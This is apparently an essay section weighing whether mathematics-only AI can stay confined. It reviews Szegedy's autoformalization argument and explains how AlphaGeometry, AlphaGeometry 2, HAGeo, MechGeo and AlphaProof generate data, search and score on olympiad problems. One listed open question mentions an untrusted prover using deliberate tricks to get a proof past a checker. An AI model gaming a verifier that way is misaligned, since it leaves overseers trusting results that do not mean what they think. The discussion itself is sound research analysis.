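A mathematics-only AI might also fail to stay narrow because mathematics is not narrow. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, argues that learning to read human mathematics and turn it into formal statements is a promising way for machines to acquire general reasoning. He offered this as a reason for enthusiasm, but it is an objection for anyone who hopes to keep a mathematical AI narrow.

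In his 2019 draft, which is bolder than the published abstract, Szegedy forecasts that machines will surpass people at general reasoning within a decade. He starts from the idea that anything people can specify exactly is mathematics, including checking a computer chip and working out the consequences of a physical model. A system that could learn to reason in any branch of mathematics should then be able to handle any science, once somebody has formalised it.

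The next step is the one that matters most for confinement. Szegedy thinks a purely formal system would run into trouble in several ways:

- Its developers would need a wide range of formal statements to train and test it, and these are scarce.
- If it invented its own definitions, its work would look to people like alien mathematics.
- Each new application would need somebody to formalise the whole subject by hand.

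Self-play does not obviously help. A Go program playing itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so it gets problems of suitable difficulty. A prover exploring on its own can generate unlimited true statements, but nearly all of them are dull, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of "interesting". Szegedy concludes that the safest course is to learn from human mathematics in the form people wrote it.

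Mathematical papers are hard to read. A paper may rely on an assumption stated many pages earlier, take its terms from a textbook whose definitions differ slightly from the formal library's, use one symbol in two senses, and contain errors that any expert would silently correct. Szegedy thinks reading such papers requires a strong understanding of natural language. He also expects reading and reasoning to improve each other, because better reasoning fills larger gaps in informal arguments, and better translation produces more formal material to learn from.

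He doubted that direct translation would work and proposed an indirect design. One network would use an image of a page to estimate the position of its formal counterpart in a space where similar statements are close together. A second would place formal statements in the same space. A third would derive new theorems from known ones, moving towards the estimated position. Whenever a non-trivial theorem was close enough to that position, the page and the theorem would be added to the training data as a pair.

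*Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), by Wu, Jiang and colleagues including Szegedy, found that large language models could perfectly translate 25.3% of a set of competition problems into formal statements. Jason Rute, who works on machine theorem proving, told Quanta Magazine (2023) that the researchers hadn't had to do much because the models had a natural ability to do this. The same article describes how Google built Minerva, a system for answering mathematics questions, by taking a model trained on general text and training it further on mathematics.

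General ability came first and formal translation followed from it, nearly the reverse of the order in Szegedy's draft. This weakens the claim that mathematics is the way to reach general intelligence. It may also be a stronger objection to mathematics-only AI than the original argument, because it suggests that the easiest way to get a strong mathematical system is to start with one trained on text about everything else.

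Defenders of confinement also have some evidence, part of it from Szegedy. In a 2020 talk, *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI*, he reported tests of DeepHOL, a Google prover, on theorems from the library of the proof assistant HOL Light. A version that imitated human proofs proved 50% of them. A version that learned by reinforcement learning, without any human proofs, proved 56%, and a combination of both methods reached 60%. These results show that a prover can learn without human proofs. However, the theorems still came from a library that people had written, and according to the draft, a large fraction of them had short proofs. The tests therefore leave open whether a system can also do without problems posed by people.

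A defender could also accept that the system must read, and give it only mathematical papers and textbooks. These explain conventions and motivations but contain little about banks or laboratories. How well a system could learn to read from them alone is an empirical question. Even with general models, translation at scale remained unfinished. In slides on the Topos Institute's website (2026), a speaker who runs a mathematics programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, praised the progress of 2025 but noted that people still checked and corrected the translations. The speaker listed statement fidelity among the open challenges.

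Szegedy's wider conclusion also needs care, because much of it depends on the condition "once somebody has formalised it". Being able to derive every consequence of a model of the economy does not give a system the model itself. Even the idea of "human level" reasoning in mathematics is imprecise. *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, in the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, asks which humans Szegedy had in mind and whether there is only one such level.

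But developers often build mathematical systems for broader purposes. Szegedy wanted a reasoning component for other AI systems, and Polu, Han and Sutskever, who trained an OpenAI prover on formal olympiad problems, presented their method as a way to speed up automated reasoning in general. Even if a prover stays confined, the technique behind it can spread to systems that are not. Szegedy seems untroubled by this. TWIML AI's podcast page, *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*, presents formal verification as his route to safe AI, which puts him closer to Tegmark and Omohundro than to Bob.

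### Where the two cases part

Some of the disagreement concerns values, such as how much capability is worth giving up for how much safety. Much of it concerns matters of fact, on which real systems could provide evidence:

1. Can a system reach olympiad level after learning only from mathematics? Training records would show whether any part of it began as a general base model, and a comparison with that part removed would show how much it contributed.
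2. Can a prover make up its own practice problems, or does it need problems that people wrote? If it needs them, it matters whether anyone can turn them into formal statements without a general language model.
3. Given similar computing power, do general models overtake specialised provers on new problems? Scores alone will not settle this if the two kinds of system had different time limits or different help from people.
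4. Does finding hard proofs require a system that chooses its steps and adjusts them to what it observes? If so, do those steps stay inside the proof assistant, or does performance improve noticeably with access to files, networks and people?
5. Do developers keep successful provers confined, or do they absorb them into general agents? Gwern's argument predicts absorption, and Drexler's predicts a lasting market for narrow services.
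6. When a checker accepts a proof from an untrusted prover, how often does the result fail to mean what people thought it meant? Errors in translation, faults in the checker and deliberate tricks by the prover would each count.
7. How much of the value of machine mathematics comes from proving statements that people chose in advance? Bob's charge of uselessness would lose much of its force if preset theorems turned out to matter outside pure mathematics.
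8. Can a true and correctly checked theorem give somebody a serious means of doing harm, for instance by breaking a cipher?

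## AlphaGeometry: olympiad geometry learned from generated data

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry has come close to a gold medallist's standard in plane geometry. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. Its language model trained only on theorems and proofs that other software had generated from random diagrams. Its performance is the strongest evidence so far that a system trained on mathematics alone can reach medal level. How strongly it supports that conclusion depends on how much the language model contributes and how much geometry differs from other areas of mathematics.

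### How AlphaGeometry solves a problem

Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. AlphaGeometry starts with its symbolic engine, a program that repeatedly applies fixed rules to the known facts to derive new ones. With only three points in the diagram, the engine runs out of new facts before it reaches the goal. The language model then adds a point D, the midpoint of BC.

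The engine can now finish the proof. AB = AC by assumption, BD = DC because D is the midpoint of BC, and triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. The two triangles are therefore congruent, since their three pairs of sides are equal, so the angle at B equals the angle at C. Because D lies on BC, these are also the angles of the original triangle.

D is an auxiliary point, one that the proof needs but the problem statement doesn't include. The engine cannot add such points because its rules only derive facts about points already in the diagram. There are infinitely many possible points, and a hard problem may need several. AlphaGeometry therefore uses its language model only to propose constructions and leaves all the deduction to the engine. A useless suggestion wastes some time, and the system then tries another.

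The engine alternates between two methods. The first applies geometric rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one". The second treats equalities between angles, distances or ratios as linear equations and solves them together. For example, it derives b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, because the first equation gives a + c = 2b and the second gives a + c = 2d. For ratios, the program takes logarithms to make the equations linear.

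### Generating the training data

People have written very few geometry proofs in formal languages, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own. Their software builds a random diagram one object at a time from a list of permitted constructions, and the engine then deduces everything it can about the diagram. For each fact the engine deduces, a procedure called traceback works backwards through the deductions and keeps only the points and steps needed to prove it.

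Suppose a random diagram contains a triangle ABC, the foot D of the perpendicular from B to AC, the foot E of the perpendicular from C to AB, and the point H where the two perpendiculars cross. The engine deduces that AH is perpendicular to BC. One proof uses the circle through A, E, H and D and the circle through B, C, D and E to show that angle BAH equals angle ECB. Triangle BEC has a right angle at E, so angles ECB and ABC add up to 90°. Angles BAH and ABC therefore add up to 90° too, which makes AH perpendicular to BC.

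Stating this theorem doesn't require D or E, since H is the point for which BH is perpendicular to AC and CH is perpendicular to AB. The software therefore moves D and E from the statement into the proof, as constructions that a solver has to think of. This way, the software creates a problem and a worked solution, including the creative step, without a person writing any of it. AlphaGeometry's generator derives consequences from premises, so every statement comes with a proof, unlike the random statements in Hobson's proposal.

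Trinh and colleagues sampled nearly a billion sets of premises, using 100,000 processors for 72 hours. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which needed auxiliary points. They trained the language model on all of them, then again on the 9 million. The model is small, with 151 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a vocabulary of 757 words that covers only points, relations and numbers.

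Szegedy had worried that a machine exploring mathematics by itself would mostly find dull theorems. Most of the theorems generated for AlphaGeometry were indeed easy, and only about 0.05% of their proofs were longer than its average proof on the olympiad test. They were still good enough to learn from, because the model only had to learn which added points help a proof, not which theorems people would find interesting.

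### The 30-problem test

The test consisted of 30 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2022. People translated them into the program's formal language, which could express 75% of the olympiad's non-combinatorial geometry problems. AlphaGeometry solved 25. The average gold medallist would have solved 25.9, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGeometry* (Trinh and Luong, 2024). That figure counts contestants' partial marks as fractions of a problem, while the program could only pass or fail each problem.

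| Solver | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing whole proofs in prose | 0 |
| Wu's method, the previous best | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with points from hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, trained only on proofs with auxiliary points | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Wu's method turns a diagram into polynomial equations in the points' coordinates and then manipulates the polynomials. In principle it can decide every problem in the test, but the calculations may take too long to finish, so Trinh and colleagues allowed 48 hours for each problem.

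The small model trained on generated geometry helped the engine solve eleven more problems than it solved alone. Suggestions from GPT-4, OpenAI's general model of 2023, added only one, although GPT-4 had been trained on a great deal of human mathematics. Trinh and colleagues also found no test problem among the 100 million training examples, so AlphaGeometry had not simply memorised the answers. It solved both geometry problems from the 2000 olympiad and both from the 2015 olympiad. Evan Chen, an olympiad coach, recommended full marks for those solutions, which would have been enough for a bronze medal.

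People still contributed a good deal of mathematics by designing the formal language, writing the engine's rules and choosing the list of constructions. AlphaGeometry learned from mathematics alone, but it started with more than the bare axioms that the strictest proposals for mathematics-only AI allow.

### AlphaGeometry 2

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to AlphaGeometry, which contributed one of the four solutions in Google DeepMind's silver-level result of 2024. Many of the changes expand the language the program uses to express problems. The original language had nine basic relations, such as "these three points lie on a line". The new one adds linear equations between angles and distances, problems that require finding a value, and problems about moving points. It also allows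 a point to satisfy three or more conditions at once. With these changes, the language can express 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. The remaining 12% involve inequalities, non-linear equations, three dimensions or an arbitrary number of points.

The new engine is over 300 times faster and can handle two names for one point, which can make a proof easier. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and the goal is to show that X lies on a certain circle. It may be easier to take a point X′ where a meets the circle, which the language model has to suggest, and show that X′ lies on b. Since a and b meet only once, X′ and X are the same point, so X lies on the circle.

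AlphaGeometry 2 also runs several searches in parallel, each with its own way of choosing points. One might explore many constructions to a shallow depth while another explores a few more deeply. When a search proves a fact about the original diagram, it adds that fact to a shared database. The training data, still generated from random diagrams, grew to around 300 million theorems, half of them with auxiliary points.

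Chervonyi and colleagues first released their results in February 2025. Some of the 45 olympiad geometry problems from 2000–2024 had to be split for the formal language, making 50 in total. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of them, and six of the eight it missed were problems it could not express. The original AlphaGeometry solved 27. On the same scale, the average gold medallist scores 40.9 and the average silver medallist 33.9. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 38 with a single search, so it needed parallel searches to exceed the gold average. It also solved 20 of 30 hard problems that experts had proposed for the olympiad but juries had never used.

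In the 2024 contest, AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry question, Problem 4, partly because AlphaProof could not. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the paper on AlphaProof, reports that Lean's library lacked so much olympiad geometry that many such problems were impractical to state. Problem 4 concerns a triangle ABC whose inscribed circle has centre I, and asks for a proof that two angles add up to 180°. One of the angles is formed at I by the lines to the midpoints of two sides, and such angles are hard to relate to the rest of the triangle. Contestants would typically use trigonometry or complex numbers.

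AlphaGeometry 2 added one point, E, on the line BI such that AEB is a right angle. The midpoint L of AB is then equally far from A, B and E, and the new point creates several pairs of similar triangles that connect L to the rest of the diagram. The engine then completed the proof. Google DeepMind reports that the solution took 19 seconds once people had translated the problem. Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, gave it full marks.

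### Training from scratch or from a pretrained model

Google DeepMind describes AlphaGeometry 2's language model as both "based on Gemini", its family of general models, and "trained from scratch". Both can be true, because a developer can reuse a model's architecture without what it has learned. Chervonyi and colleagues also trained some models that did not start from scratch, and their comparison of the two kinds is directly relevant to whether an AI loses anything by being trained only on mathematics.

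They first checked whether the form of the data mattered. They translated all the generated theorems into simple English, and a model trained on the translations solved as many olympiad problems as a model of the same size trained on the formal version. Replacing the small specialised vocabulary with Gemini's 300,000-entry vocabulary also made no difference. They could therefore take a model that already handled English and train it on generated geometry.

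The chosen model had 3.3 billion parameters and had already been trained on public mathematics datasets. At first it predicted the geometry data better than a model of the same size trained from scratch, but the difference disappeared after about 200 billion tokens (short pieces of text). The two models performed on par on the olympiad problems, and smaller models did equally well.

In the full system, however, the two kinds of model suggested slightly different points, and combining them in the shared search raised the overall solve rate. The best score may therefore be partly due to pretraining on human mathematical writing, but Chervonyi and colleagues give no score for the full system without the pretrained model. I think variety among the models is the more likely explanation. The researchers also tested a model that learned from scratch but took the diagram as an image, and it improved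 the combination even though it solved no more olympiad problems by itself.

The comparison is also weaker evidence about the effect of general text than the word "pretrained" might suggest. Chervonyi and colleagues describe the earlier training data only as public mathematics datasets, which some defenders of confinement would allow. It remains unknown whether a model that had also read about other subjects would choose better points.

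A general model is clearly useful for translating the problems. Chervonyi and colleagues gave Gemini several dozen hand-translated examples, then had it translate each new problem five times and merge the attempts. It succeeded on 33 of 44 problems. With this addition, AlphaGeometry 2 took 20 seconds to solve the 2025 olympiad's geometry problem from its ordinary wording. The part that finds proofs can be confined to mathematics, but a person or a general model has to translate the problems first.

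### Later solvers

Several later programs use less learning than AlphaGeometry, and some use none. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found that the original test had underrated Wu's method, an older algebraic approach. It solved 21 of the 30 problems when combined with a symbolic engine and 27 when combined with AlphaGeometry.

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, removed the neural network. Their program, HAGeo, solved 25 of the 30 problems by adding auxiliary points at random. It solved 28 when it favoured points with special properties, such as the intersection of three lines or a midpoint that also lies on an existing circle. It found these points by calculating coordinates in an accurate drawing.

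HAGeo matched the original AlphaGeometry's score of 25 without a neural network, which shows that a fast engine and many attempts can replace one on this test. It does not show that AlphaGeometry's network was useless, because HAGeo had a better engine, about 20 times faster and able to handle two names for one point. AlphaGeometry 2's models also depend heavily on repeated attempts. Without a search tree, a model's single best guess solved only 2 of 26 problems that need auxiliary points, while 32 varied guesses solved 9.

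HAGeo has no training data, which makes it ideal for anyone who wants a tool limited in what it has learned, but it also makes the 30-problem test a much less informative measure of how much a machine can learn from mathematics alone. Duan and colleagues also consider the test fairly easy, with an average difficulty of 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 7, and built a harder set of 409 problems. They report that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong. AlphaGeometry's engine is a large specialised program, so a proof it accepts deserves less trust than one accepted by Lean's kernel.

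TongGeometry, which also combines a neural network with a symbolic engine, both sets and solves problems. Chervonyi and colleagues report that it solves all 30 problems but relies on diagrams from human problems to guide its data generation. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) reports that a qualifying competition for China's team used one of TongGeometry's problems and that an American contest shortlisted two others. This is some evidence that a narrow system can produce problems people find worthwhile, though this one had human examples to follow.

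Other researchers have moved towards general language models. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen et al., 2025) presents InternGeometry, a language-model agent that repeatedly proposes intermediate claims and constructions. It solved 44 of the 50 problems, including the two that AlphaGeometry 2 had attempted but failed to solve. It needed only 13,000 training examples, or 0.004% of AlphaGeometry 2's data, but that figure excludes the earlier training of the underlying language model. The symbolic engine could not express most of the problems that InternGeometry missed.

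*MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean instead of the special geometry language. One general model, Claude Opus 4.8, translates the problem, and another, GPT-5.6 Sol, plans and writes the proof. The prover works in a sandbox with Lean and a private workspace but no web access. It can call computer algebra software, and Lean checks the results, much as Sarma and Hay had hoped. To show that a polynomial q is zero whenever p₁, …, pₙ are all zero, the software looks for multipliers c₁, …, cₙ such that q = c₁p₁ + … + cₙpₙ. Checking this identity is routine even when the multipliers are hard to find.

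MechGeo proved 29 of 43 past olympiad problems as translated. For the other 14, it proved that the translated statement was false, usually because the translation omitted an assumption that human readers take for granted. One formal version allowed a "parallelogram" whose corners all lay on one line. Experts repaired the 14 statements, and MechGeo then proved them all. It also translated and proved Problem 2 of the 2026 olympiad without such help.

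MechGeo's results depended heavily on the general ability of its language model. On a wider set of 200 statements, it proved 67 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 145 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In AlphaGeometry 2, a small model trained from scratch did as well as a larger pretrained one, probably because the engine does all the deduction and the model only has to choose which points to add. A model working in Lean has to plan and write the whole proof. MechGeo's specialised tools also mattered, since removing the external algebra software cut the number of proofs from 73 to 29 in tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 231 statements.

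Generated geometry problems are now also used to train general models. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) describes software that removes the auxiliary constructions from generated problems and trains large language models to recover them, the same task AlphaGeometry was originally trained on.

### Why geometry is a special case

Trinh and colleagues list four things that their method needs in any field:

- a formal implementation of the field's objects and definitions
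- a way to generate random premises
- a symbolic engine that draws conclusions from them
- a traceback procedure that finds what each conclusion depended on

All four are unusually easy to get in geometry. Nine relations between points were enough to state most olympiad geometry problems. A random diagram almost always has some provable property, and the engine can apply its rules until they yield nothing new in seconds or minutes, so there is no practical limit to the data. Most false claims can also be ruled out immediately with an accurate drawing, since two angles that differ in the drawing cannot be equal in general. In Google DeepMind's announcement, Fields medalist Ngô Bảo Châu compared olympiad geometry to chess because there are few sensible moves at each step.

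Number theory and combinatorics are much less convenient. A claim about every whole number can hold for the first million cases and still be false. Combinatorics problems may involve games, colourings or processes, each with its own definitions, and Trinh and colleagues say formal versions of the subject are still immature. Wu's method can decide any plane geometry statement built from equalities, given enough time, but no algorithm can decide every statement about the whole numbers. Olympiad problems are far from that limit, but the limit suggests why nobody has an engine for number theory that relies so little on a language model.

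Inequalities are a more promising candidate. Trinh and colleagues rewrote the proof of an inequality from the 1964 olympiad in the same form as a geometry proof, with the creative step corresponding to an auxiliary point. Chervonyi and colleagues cite two later systems that combine language models with symbolic engines to prove olympiad inequalities. But when they considered adding geometric inequalities to AlphaGeometry 2, they ended up with several pages of new rules, the kind of manual formalisation Szegedy had complained about, and left them out of the system.

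### What would settle the question

The missing experiment in geometry is a fairly simple comparison of two runs of AlphaGeometry 2's full search, using the same number and size of models. Every model in the first run would be trained from scratch on generated theorems, while some in the second would first be trained on general text. Both versions would be tested on hard problems written after their training ended, because older tests no longer distinguish good systems from lucky ones. Outsiders cannot easily run this experiment because Google DeepMind shares the symbolic engine but not the code for training the models or running the full search.

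Even a clear win for the models trained from scratch would not show whether the method works outside geometry. To test that, researchers would have to choose another field, such as number theory, write its definitions and rules, and train a system on generated problems alone. If the system then solved new olympiad problems at a medallist's rate, the case for mathematics-only AI would no longer rest on geometry alone. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the engine might just have been too weak. It would be stronger evidence against the method if a system with the same engine succeeded when trained on problems written by people.

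## AlphaProof: how it was trained and where general language models came in

AlphaGeometry's method depends on its symbolic engine, and nobody has a comparable one for algebra or number theory. For those subjects, Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean. It trained on human-written problems that a general language model had translated into Lean. Thomas Hubert and colleagues published the method in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* in November 2025, more than a year after the system's silver-level result.

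Whether AlphaProof counts as a mathematics-only AI depends largely on when it used the general model. If the model only helps to make training data, it can be switched off before anyone uses the prover, but if it helps with each new problem, the working system includes the model and everything it has learned about the world.

### Learning to write Lean

AlphaProof's central component is a neural network with 3 billion parameters, close to the size of the one in AlphaGeometry 2. AlphaProof's network takes a Lean goal and the available hypotheses as input, then generates possible tactics and estimates how far the goal is from a finished proof.

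The developers first trained this network on text, to predict the next token and restore passages they had removed. According to *AlphaProof Paper* (2025), a reader's notes on a blog post by the developer Julian Schrittwieser, they used only mathematics and code, leaving out the large web collections used to train general models. The paper's supplement gives the size of the text as 300 billion tokens and the length of training as 3 million steps of 4,096 examples each. If every example was full length, training covered the whole collection about 50 times.

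This is far more than Hobson would allow. Mathematical writing and code contain plenty of English, and program comments may mention companies, bugs or colleagues. But the network has learned from a much narrower range of text than a general base model.

The developers then trained it on Mathlib, using 300,000 pairs of a goal and the tactic a human author applied to it. The proof about even numbers at the start of this report would supply five such pairs. This stage took only 500 steps and taught the network to write plausible tactics, but imitation alone gives a prover little practice at problems that nobody has solved in Lean.

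### Eighty versions of each problem

To get more practice material, the developers fine-tuned Gemini to translate problem statements from English into Lean. Hubert told reporters in July 2024 that the model had translated a million of them, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024). When the paper appeared, *Nature*'s press release put the number of resulting Lean statements at 80 million, about 80 for each original problem.

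Gemini supplied only the problem statements, and AlphaProof had to find the proofs itself. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) accordingly describes the translation as an engine for generating data.

Many of the 80 million statements probably don't mean what the original problem meant, but AlphaProof can still learn from them by proving or disproving them as written. For example, n < 2n holds for every positive whole number n. Leaving out "positive" in translation makes the claim false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0 is not less than 0. AlphaProof can then prove that the claim is false, with n = 0 as the counterexample. According to the supplement, 50% of attempts in the main training run were set to be attempts at disproof.

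A mistranslated statement is still a valid training exercise, because Lean can check a proof or disproof of it. It may be too easy to teach much, but it won't teach a false rule of inference. The translation must be accurate only when somebody wants the answer to a particular question. Even a correct proof of a mistranslated contest problem would have earned no points, and the developers had people translate the contest problems by hand.

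### Searching for a proof

AlphaProof's search adapts AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. A Lean goal replaces the board position, and a tactic replaces the move. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) gives a fairly clear account of an open prover that closely follows the same design.

The program keeps a tree of the goals it has reached. In each round it walks down the tree, preferring tactics that look promising or that it has rarely tried. When it reaches a goal it hasn't explored, the network suggests new tactics, six at a time in AlphaProof's case. Lean runs them immediately, and the program discards any that cause an error. The network then estimates the difficulty of the new goals, and the program uses these estimates to update the scores further up the tree.

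A prover has no opponent and, unlike a chess program, never has to commit to a move. It can return to an earlier goal at any time and get more tactics from the network.

Another complication of proof search, absent in chess, is that one tactic can leave several goals that all need a proof. Kripner and Straka give the example of proving that n × m = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0. Considering separately whether each number is zero gives four cases. The prover can work on them in any order, spend more time on the difficult ones and keep each case it has proved.

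Some goals can't be separated this cleanly because they share an unknown. To prove 2 ≤ 5 by way of some unknown number m, a prover has to show that 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5. Choosing m = 9 settles the first inequality but makes the second impossible. Kripner and Straka's program keeps such goals together.

### How a split goal is scored

The reward favours short proofs, and where a proof branches, only the longest branch counts. Suppose a tactic splits a goal into two. One of the new goals needs two more tactics and the other needs five. Each tactic costs one point, so the score is

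−1 + min(−2, −5) = −6.

Now suppose another tactic leaves a single goal that needs six more tactics. Its score is −1 − 6 = −7, so the program ranks the split higher, even though the split takes eight tactics in total and the alternative takes seven. If the reward counted all the tactics, the program would rank the alternative higher.

Scoring by the hardest branch encourages the prover to break a problem into pieces of similar difficulty. It also prevents an easy piece from raising the score of an attempt that contains a hopeless one. If the prover has proved three of four cases and the last appears to need 30 more steps, the whole attempt is still scored as needing at least 30.

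The resulting proofs can be startlingly short. One problem from the 2020 olympiad concerns real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 whose sum is 1, and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1.

AlphaProof's proof has two main commands. The first cites a Mathlib theorem, the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, to show that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The second calls `nlinarith`, a tactic that looks for ways to combine known inequalities, with the cubes of a few differences such as a − b as hints. Choosing the theorem and the hints takes some skill, but much of the remaining work was already done in Mathlib.

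Other proofs in the supplement are close to unreadable. In one calculation of an integral, AlphaProof separately considers the case in which there are no real numbers. Lean accepts this unnecessary step, which only makes the branch slightly longer. Kripner and Straka's prover also produces roundabout proofs. Its proof that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) took 30 tactics, one of which cited identities about sines and cosines, before a clean-up program cut it to three. Proofs like these don't look like imitations of human writing, as one would expect if much of the prover's style came from practice.

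### Choosing what to practise

With 80 million statements of very uneven difficulty, the choice of problems matters a good deal. A part of the system called the matchmaker makes this choice from the prover's record on each statement. After eight attempts, it gives a statement a weight:

| Record so far | Weight |
|---|---|
| Proved on some attempts but not reliably | 1 |
| Neither proved nor disproved | 0.1 |
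| Proved 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

If 100 of 1,000 statements fall in the top row, 300 in the second, 400 in the third and 200 in the last, the weights add up to 100 + 30 + 0.4 = 130.4. About 77% of the attempts then go to the 100 statements at the edge of the prover's ability. As the prover improves, these statements become routine and harder ones replace them.

The matchmaker also sets how much search each attempt gets. The first attempt at a statement gets 250 rounds, and each failure raises the allowance by 17%, up to a limit of 16,000. It takes 27 failures to reach that limit. This keeps the system from wasting much computing on impossible statements before it has tried the easy ones.

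AlphaProof adds its successful proofs to a store of up to 60 million pairs of goals and tactics, and the network keeps training on these pairs. The training improves its search, so it finds harder proofs and adds them to the store. A tenth of the training examples still come from Mathlib.

Szegedy's worry about dull theorems hardly applies to AlphaProof, because its training drew on a million problems that people had thought worth posing.

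### Training on a single problem

For the hardest problems, more searching with the same network was not enough, so the developers continued the training while the system was working on the problem, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning. A language model produces up to millions of variants of the problem, and AlphaProof trains on these alongside the original. In examples that Rute (2024) reports from an interview with Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president at Google DeepMind, a variant might cover only even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some bound.

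Problem 2 of the 2024 olympiad shows why this could help. The task is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same for all large enough n. The only answer is a = b = 1.

An invented variant might fix b = 1. The two numbers are then aⁿ + 1 and a + 1. When n is odd, a + 1 divides aⁿ + 1, so the greatest common divisor is a + 1. When n is even, dividing aⁿ + 1 by a + 1 leaves a remainder of 2 (or 0, if a = 1), so the greatest common divisor is at most 2. The greatest common divisor can be the same for odd and even n only if a + 1 is at most 2, which means a = 1.

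The full problem can be solved the same way, by finding one kind of n that forces a large common divisor and another kind that rules it out, with ab + 1 in place of a + 1. After the prover solves the variant, training on that solution changes its network, making it more likely to suggest the right steps for the original.

In this stage, the search starts with 125 rounds and doubles the number after each failure. A quarter of the training examples come from earlier material, including proofs from the main run. Adapting the network to a single problem in this way takes a lot of computing. Hubert and colleagues used up to 500 TPU-days on each benchmark problem, where a TPU-day is one of Google's AI processors running for a day.

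### The 2024 olympiad

AlphaProof trained for some weeks before the contest. It solved Problems 1, 2 and 6, two in algebra and one in number theory, while AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Problem 6 was the hardest of the contest, and Google DeepMind notes that only five of the 609 contestants solved it. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers marked the four solutions and gave each full points. The total of 28, which took days of computing, was one point short of gold. Fifty-eight contestants won gold.

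Four of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Lean has no direct way to state "find all pairs", so somebody must first propose an answer, such as "only (1, 1)", and turn the question into the theorem that this answer is correct. Google DeepMind's 2024 announcement described this simply as AlphaProof generating candidates and then proving or disproving them.

A reader quoted the later paper's fuller account in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a thread opened by Wieser (2025), one of the developers. For Problems 1, 2, 5 and 6, the developers asked the public version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for hundreds of candidate answers, letting it run Python programs and giving it some handwritten examples to follow. The candidates included the right answer for each problem.

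For some problems, guessing the answer is a small contribution. In Problem 2, a short program can try a = 1 and b = 2, find that the greatest common divisor alternates between 3 and 1, and reject the pair. After a few dozen pairs, (1, 1) is the obvious guess. Proving that no other pair works is the hard part. Problem 5 is clearer evidence that guessing wasn't the bottleneck, because Gemini also found that answer and AlphaProof still couldn't prove it. But a wrong guess would have left AlphaProof with a false theorem to prove and no points, so the contest system needed something to supply the answers.

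### Results on older problems

The supplement also gives results for a collection of past olympiad problems in Lean. The first two rows of the table show results from search with the trained network, and the last two show results with training on variants added.

| Method and computing per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
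| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The second row matters most for the question of confinement because it covers AlphaProof with no further training and no language model writing variants. Under those conditions, it proved more than half the algebra problems and three-fifths of the number theory problems, which is a strong result for a small network working alone with Lean.

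Training on variants helped further, but the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the variants. The last row uses 1,000 times as much computing as the second, and a longer ordinary search would presumably have solved some of the extra problems. Returns were also falling by then, as going from 50 to 500 TPU-days added about five percentage points in algebra and in number theory and under three in combinatorics.

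With its largest compute budget, AlphaProof proved 66.7% of the number theory problems, 64.3% of the analysis problems and 38.9% of the linear algebra problems from the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates. Later systems have done much better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two Lean agents that each solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam.

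Combinatorics is the obvious weakness. *alphaproof and the imo*, an essay written before the 2025 contest, suggests that the unsolved problems needed deeper understanding and more creativity, while the system could work through the others laboriously. But AlphaProof solved Problem 6, which nearly all the contestants failed to solve, and that is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The difficulty may instead come from Lean. An olympiad combinatorics problem often describes a game or a board in a few sentences that a reader pictures at once, while a formal proof has to build each object from definitions. The scores fit either explanation. According to the press release, Hubert and colleagues acknowledge limits on other forms of difficult problems.

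The 2024 contest is better evidence of ability than the older problems because its questions could not have been in the training data, but there were only six of them. In February 2026 a reader of the Lean thread asked why one of the paper's figures marks Problem 2 as unsolved while another shows AlphaProof's complete proof of it. Nobody had answered by the end of that month. One possible explanation is that the benchmark run and the contest run had different outcomes.

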